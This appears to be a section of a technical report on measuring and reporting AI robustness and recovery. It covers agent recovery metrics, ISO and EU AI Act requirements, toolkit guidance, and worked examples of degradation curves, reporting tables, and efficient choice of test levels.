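Two agents with the same final success rate can differ in how quickly they recover from a problem. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, measured recovery in an agent that manages a small simulated power grid. They gave the agent false readings without changing the grid itself, then compared its reward, a running score for how well it manages the grid, with its reward in an unperturbed run. They recorded:

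- the degradation time, from the start of the perturbation to the lowest reward
- the restoration time, from that lowest point to the highest reward afterwards
- the area between the perturbed and unperturbed reward curves, which combines the size and duration of the loss.

In one example, reward took about 190 steps to reach its lowest point and 110 to recover. At five minutes a step, that is about 16 hours of decline and 9 hours of recovery.

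They also calculated an area from how closely the grid's state matched its state in the unperturbed run. The table gives both areas per 1,000 steps at five fault rates.

| Chance of a new fault at each step (%) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area based on reward | 47 | 146 | 55 | 111 | 78 |
| Area based on the state of the grid | 7.6 | 9.8 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 |

The area based on the grid's state rises steadily with the fault rate, while the one based on reward fluctuates. One reason may be that the perturbed agent sometimes earns more than the unperturbed one while catching up, which offsets earlier losses. The averages also come from only 35 simulated runs.

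Recovery scores can mislead if the system fails completely. Tjhay and colleagues trained an attacker to strike at the most damaging moments, and the grid then survived less than 30% as long as usual. Yet this attacker caused the fewest drops in reward per 1,000 steps, so a report on recovery should also include survival time.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a software agent recovers after a tool fails and how many extra calls it makes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when all the tools worked, 49% when a tool returned a temporary error message, and only 6% when a tool temporarily returned a plausible but wrong result. A prompt warning about possible failures raised completion to 75.5% with error messages and 28% with wrong results, and barely changed it when all the tools worked. Much of the original loss therefore came from failures the model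 could handle once warned.

Recovery can also take more tokens. In AgentPerturb, Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more on average under perturbation. The median hardly changed, so most of the increase came from a few very long runs.

A test can measure recovery only if it continues after an error. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) studied errors in the hardware that runs a model, and let agents continue after a faulty output. The agents recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of malformed tool calls, either by noticing that nothing had changed or by checking the call against the tool's specification. They never recovered from faults that produced output with no valid action, because the test ended the run whenever that happened.

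## What is reported in practice, and what should stand beside accuracy

Researchers ran most of the experiments so far, and even they often test only one strength. Of the 22 papers on attacks that Risse and colleagues counted, 12 did this. Companies that build or buy AI systems also have standards, laws and official guidance to work from. Many of these call for robustness, but none of those described below requires anyone to publish a degradation curve.

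### ISO's standards for neural networks

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the 24029 series on testing the robustness of neural networks. The documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Part 1, a survey of methods (ISO, 2021), defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No system can do that, so the working definition is narrower. A tester picks one or more metrics, sets a threshold for each, and checks whether the system meets the thresholds on suitable test data.

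If the system fails, the tester returns to an earlier step, and one of the listed options is to modify the metrics. This is reasonable when the metric was a poor choice, but it also lets a company keep changing the metric until the system passes. A reader would notice only if the company reported every metric it tried.

Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers mathematical proofs of robustness, as a complement to testing. Part 3 (ISO, 2025) covers statistical tests and is the closest to the stepwise tests in this report. ISO circulated Part 3 as a draft in December 2025 and its members have finished voting on it, but ISO still lists it as under development.

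The draft's simplest test compares performance under normal and perturbed conditions. A system counts as robust if the drop is smaller than a threshold the tester set beforehand. The draft suggests measuring the error rate under attacks of one fixed maximum size. Testers must also try meaningful combinations of perturbations, which is a good rule given how badly some robots and classifiers handled two kinds of damage at once. The draft mentions noise of increasing strength only as an example of how to check whether a network's output stays the same.

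Setting the threshold in advance is sensible, but a drop measured at one strength doesn't show whether there is a cliff just beyond it. The cliff model in the first section loses 4 points by level 2 and 46 by level 3. It passes a test at level 2 with a 10-point threshold, while the steady model loses 20 points and fails.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding law for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Makers must declare the systems' accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backup or fail-safe plans.

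Article 15 doesn't name a robustness metric. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the level of robustness that users can expect and any known circumstances that could affect it, but it doesn't prescribe a metric either. Neither article requires accuracy figures at several strengths of damage.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

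The Act leaves the technical details to European standards. According to the European Commission, these are voluntary, but a company that follows them is presumed to meet the law's requirements. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed the August 2025 deadline.

The robustness standard still seems to be at an early stage. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), expected Part 2 of a "trustworthiness framework" to cover both accuracy and robustness, but StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page now describes Part 2 as a transparency standard. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, Germany's standards institute, lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. Both have a start date of 4 August 2026, 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply.

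Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, criticise the Act for setting general objectives without metrics or thresholds, which leaves companies to interpret them. They want standards for particular fields, because the kind of damage that matters depends on how a system is used. Resistance to attacks is crucial for a self-driving car, for example, but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

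No single threshold would suit every system, but a general standard could require a common format for reporting results, such as a table of accuracy at each strength of damage. That table is useful whether the damage is blur in an X-ray or typing errors in a complaint.

AESIA has published a non-binding guide for companies to use until the standards are ready. In it, AESIA asks companies to document the minimum acceptable value of each robustness metric, and to provide a way to alert a human operator or shut the system down when they can't guarantee those values. However, most of the metrics listed are ordinary performance measures, such as the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error. A tester can learn about robustness from these only by calculating them under different conditions.

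One of AESIA's examples is a system that detects false reports. The company randomly changes 5% of the words in each report and studies how the system's output changes. Repeating this with 10% and 20% of the words would be easy, and would show whether the system is close to failing at 5% or could tolerate many more changes.

### Advice from defence researchers and toolkits

Brown and colleagues make the clearest call for reporting how performance degrades, recommending that the US Department of Defense encourage degradation curves and, when appropriate, require them. The department funded their work, but the recommendations are not its policy.

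They also recommend that an evaluator independent of the developer hold the test data, because data that the developer has received are no longer unseen. Where possible, testers should change the real conditions as well as the recorded data. To test a speech system, for example, they should ask someone to repeat a phrase with different levels of background noise in the room, and also add noise to the audio file.

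NRTK advises choosing a range of strengths for the simulated damage that matches real operating conditions, and deciding before the test how large a drop would matter. A 2% drop in detection accuracy might be acceptable for counting vehicles but not for identifying threats. NRTK also recommends presenting the results as signs of a possible weakness, since simulated damage only approximates real damage.

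HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for a library that tests models against attacks, recommends measuring performance as a function of the attacker's effort, such as the size of the change to the image or the number of queries to the model. It defines robust accuracy over all the images and adversarial accuracy over only those that the model classified correctly before the attack.

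If a model gets 60 of 100 images right, and under attack 54 of those 60 stay right and the other 40 stay wrong, its adversarial accuracy is 90% (54 of 60) and its robust accuracy is 54% (54 of 100). HEART suggests that subtracting either score from clean accuracy indicates robustness. But subtracting 90% from the clean accuracy of 60% gives −30 points, as if the attack had improved the model. Only robust accuracy has the same denominator as clean accuracy, so only that subtraction gives a meaningful drop.

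### Results in system cards

AI developers often publish a system card, a document describing a new model's tests and risks. The GraphWalks scores mentioned earlier come from one and cover only two text lengths, so a reader can't recover a curve from them.

A developer can also report how often attacks succeed within different numbers of attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time on the first attempt. If every attempt has the same independent chance, the success rate rises to 40% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. If the attack always works on the same 5% of targets and never on the rest, the success rate stays at 5%. Results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts would show which case is closer to the truth.

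However, that curve shows how the model holds up against repeated attempts, not stronger attacks. A steep rise between 10 and 100 attempts can come from repetition alone. To show whether the model degrades abruptly, the developer would have to fix the number of attempts and vary the strength of the attack.

### What to report

The table lists ten things to report with any claim that a model degrades gradually or abruptly. Items marked "Synthesis" follow from the arithmetic and experiments in earlier sections and are not explicit recommendations in any of the guidance above.

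| What to report | Problem if it is missing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | A small drop may only reflect a low starting point | HEART |
| Accuracy at every level, for every perturbation type | Averages can hide cliffs | Brown and colleagues; Swingler |
| Strengths in physical or measured units | Uneven spacing can look like a cliff | Brown and colleagues |
| The largest step and its position | Two models with equal averages can fail at different strengths | Synthesis |
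| The worst perturbation type, beside the average | Good results on other types can hide a failure | Synthesis |
| The weights in any average | Readers can't tell which mix of conditions it describes | Synthesis |
| Reversals | A later rise can hide an earlier loss | NRTK on investigating them; synthesis on reporting them |
| The chance or floor level | A model that has failed completely can look stable | Synthesis |
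| Paired uncertainty for each drop | Luck can look like a cliff | ISO on using a statistical test; synthesis on pairing |
| Numbers of inputs and random draws | Readers can't judge how reliable the results are | Brown and colleagues on inputs; synthesis on draws |

The second item, the full set of accuracies, matters most because readers can work out several of the others from it. They can find the largest step, the worst type and any reversals, and recalculate the average with their own weights. For a test like ImageNet-C, with 15 types and five levels, this takes 76 numbers per model, including clean accuracy. That may be too many for the main text, but they fit in an appendix or a downloadable file.

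Readers can't work out the physical strengths from the accuracies. Swingler describes how much damage it takes to bring accuracy below 50%. For ResNet50, covering 3% of the pixels with small black boxes is enough. An engineer can compare that figure with the amount of dirt on a real lens, whereas a level number would be meaningless without the software that produced it.

The number of random draws is easy to leave out of a report. A test of 1,000 photographs with one noise pattern each gives 1,000 results per noise level, as does a test of 100 photographs with ten patterns each. The second test shows more about how results vary with the noise pattern, but much less about how the model handles other photographs. Language models and robots that act partly at random also need repeated runs, to show how much their results vary by chance.

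Swingler also recorded the average probability that each classifier gave to the correct label and the label's average position in the classifier's list of answers. These measures are worth adding when available because they can show that a classifier's confidence in the correct label is falling while its accuracy is still high, which could be an early sign of an abrupt drop. They don't replace accuracy, since a user who acts on the top answer gains nothing from a correct label in second place.

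### An example with two models

These invented results show the accuracy, in per cent, of two image classifiers. The testers used the same 1,000 photographs at every level and one random noise pattern per photograph. There are ten equally common categories, so chance accuracy is 10%.

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average, levels 1–4 | Largest step (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
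| **Blur width (pixels)** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | | |
| Early-drop model | 92 | 70 | 69 | 67 | 66 | 68.0 | 22, from 0 to 2 pixels |
| Late-drop model | 92 | 91 | 89 | 30 | 20 | 57.5 | 59, from 4 to 6 pixels |
| **Noise (% of brightness range)** | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | | |
| Early-drop model | 92 | 90 | 68 | 67 | 65 | 72.5 | 22, from 5% to 10% |
| Late-drop model | 92 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 22 | 71.5 | 64, from 15% to 20% |

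With equal weights for blur and noise, the early-drop model averages 70.3% and the late-drop model 64.5%. Both models do worst on blur. There are no reversals. If few answers change from wrong to right, the 95% confidence interval for each of the largest steps is about ±3 points.

For both types of damage, the early-drop model has the better average but also reaches its cliff first. Someone who saw only the averages would choose it for every job.

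That would be a mistake for a warehouse camera whose images are sharp half the time, blurred by 2 pixels a quarter of the time, and blurred by 4 pixels the other quarter. The late-drop model would be right 91% of the time and the early-drop model only 81%. The late-drop model's cliff lies between 4 and 6 pixels of blur, so it doesn't matter here as long as the blur never exceeds 4 pixels.

An outdoor camera might produce sharp images 95% of the time and images blurred by 8 pixels during storms, the other 5%. The early-drop model would then be right 90.7% of the time overall and the late-drop model 88.4%. The overall difference is small because storms are rare, but during a storm the early-drop model is right 66% of the time and the late-drop model only 20%. If mistakes in storms are especially serious, the early-drop model is clearly the better choice.

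If the job needs 80% accuracy in a storm, neither model is suitable, and the engineer needs a backup for bad weather. The late-drop model could then be the better choice the rest of the time, provided that something reliably detects the blur and switches to the backup before the model's accuracy drops sharply.

### The case for a single score

A single number is still useful. Kim and colleagues ranked 1,174 classifiers, which nobody could do by looking at their curves. A buyer comparing bids needs a rule that all the bidders know in advance, or each bidder will advertise whichever result makes its own model look best. Testing can also be expensive. Cui and colleagues ran 168,000 simulated robot episodes, which would be impractical with real robots.

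Saving work is the weakest of these reasons. An average over five levels already requires results at all five, so publishing them takes almost no extra effort. Testing at a single strength does take less work, but it can't show the shape of the curve.

Ranking and buying require a score, and it is best to choose one for a stated use before testing, then publish the full table with it. The buyer of the outdoor camera could score each model by its expected accuracy, with weights of 95% for sharp images and 5% for heavy blur, and require at least 60% accuracy in heavy blur. The early-drop model would win because the late-drop model falls below that minimum. The buyer of the warehouse camera could apply different weights to the same table without new tests.

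Fixing the rule in advance matters because a rule chosen afterward can produce almost any result. Suppose a buyer follows ISO's draft and accepts a model if its accuracy drops by less than a set amount under blur. Only the late-drop model passes with a limit of 10 points at 4 pixels, and only the early-drop model passes with a limit of 30 points at 8 pixels. Both limits could be reasonable, so a buyer who chose between them after seeing the results could justify picking either model.

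Developers can also tune a model to a rule they know. Brown and colleagues note that developers have a strong incentive to meet the evaluator's criteria, whether or not this makes the model better in use. One of Durgule's clothing classifiers, for example, did well at the attack size used in its training but collapsed at twice that size. An evaluator could reduce this problem by announcing the formula and the range of strengths in advance but keeping the exact strengths secret until the test.

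Many readers will still quote the score and ignore the table. But readers whose conditions differ from the stated use need the table to see how a model would do in their own.

### Choosing levels on a limited budget

Measuring accuracy at every half-pixel of blur from 0 to 8 pixels takes 17 measurements, including one on the clean images. A tester needs fewer measurements if they start with widely spaced blur strengths and add more where accuracy drops fastest. For the late-drop model, they could start with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 pixels, find the steepest drop between 4 and 6, and add 4.5, 5 and 5.5. These eight measurements locate the drop to within half a pixel, if most of it falls between two neighbouring strengths.

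Testing one new strength at a time can be even more efficient. The tester measures accuracy at 5 pixels, keeps whichever half of the range has the larger drop, and divides that half again. Three extra tests narrow the cliff's location from a 2-pixel range to a quarter of a pixel. But each test has to wait for the previous result, and the method can miss a second, smaller cliff in a discarded half.

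Measurements at widely spaced levels also limit how large an undetected cliff could be elsewhere on the curve. The late-drop model loses 2 points between 2 and 4 pixels, so if accuracy never rises in that range, no smaller step within it can lose more than 2 points. This reasoning fails if accuracy dips and then recovers between two levels. Testing one or two randomly chosen strengths in the flat parts of the curve takes little compute and can reveal such dips, though it won't catch all of them.

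The largest measured drop tends to be partly due to chance, so after choosing noise levels this way, the tester should keep those levels fixed and measure accuracy again on new photographs with new noise patterns.

This can still take fewer model runs than testing every half-pixel. Exploring with 300 photographs at eight strengths takes 2,400 runs, and confirming the results with 1,000 new photographs at the same strengths takes another 8,000. Testing 1,000 photographs at all 17 strengths would take 17,000. Three hundred photographs are enough to find a 59-point drop but too few to reliably locate a drop of 2 or 3 points.

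Adding levels near a cliff also changes any simple average. With the three extra levels, the late-drop model is tested at seven levels of blur, three of them between 4 and 6 pixels. That narrow range would get over 40% of the weight, even if such blur is rare in use. The tester should score the model with the weights chosen at the start and use the extra levels only to locate the cliff. When comparing models, the tester should run all of them at every added level, because their cliffs may be at different levels.
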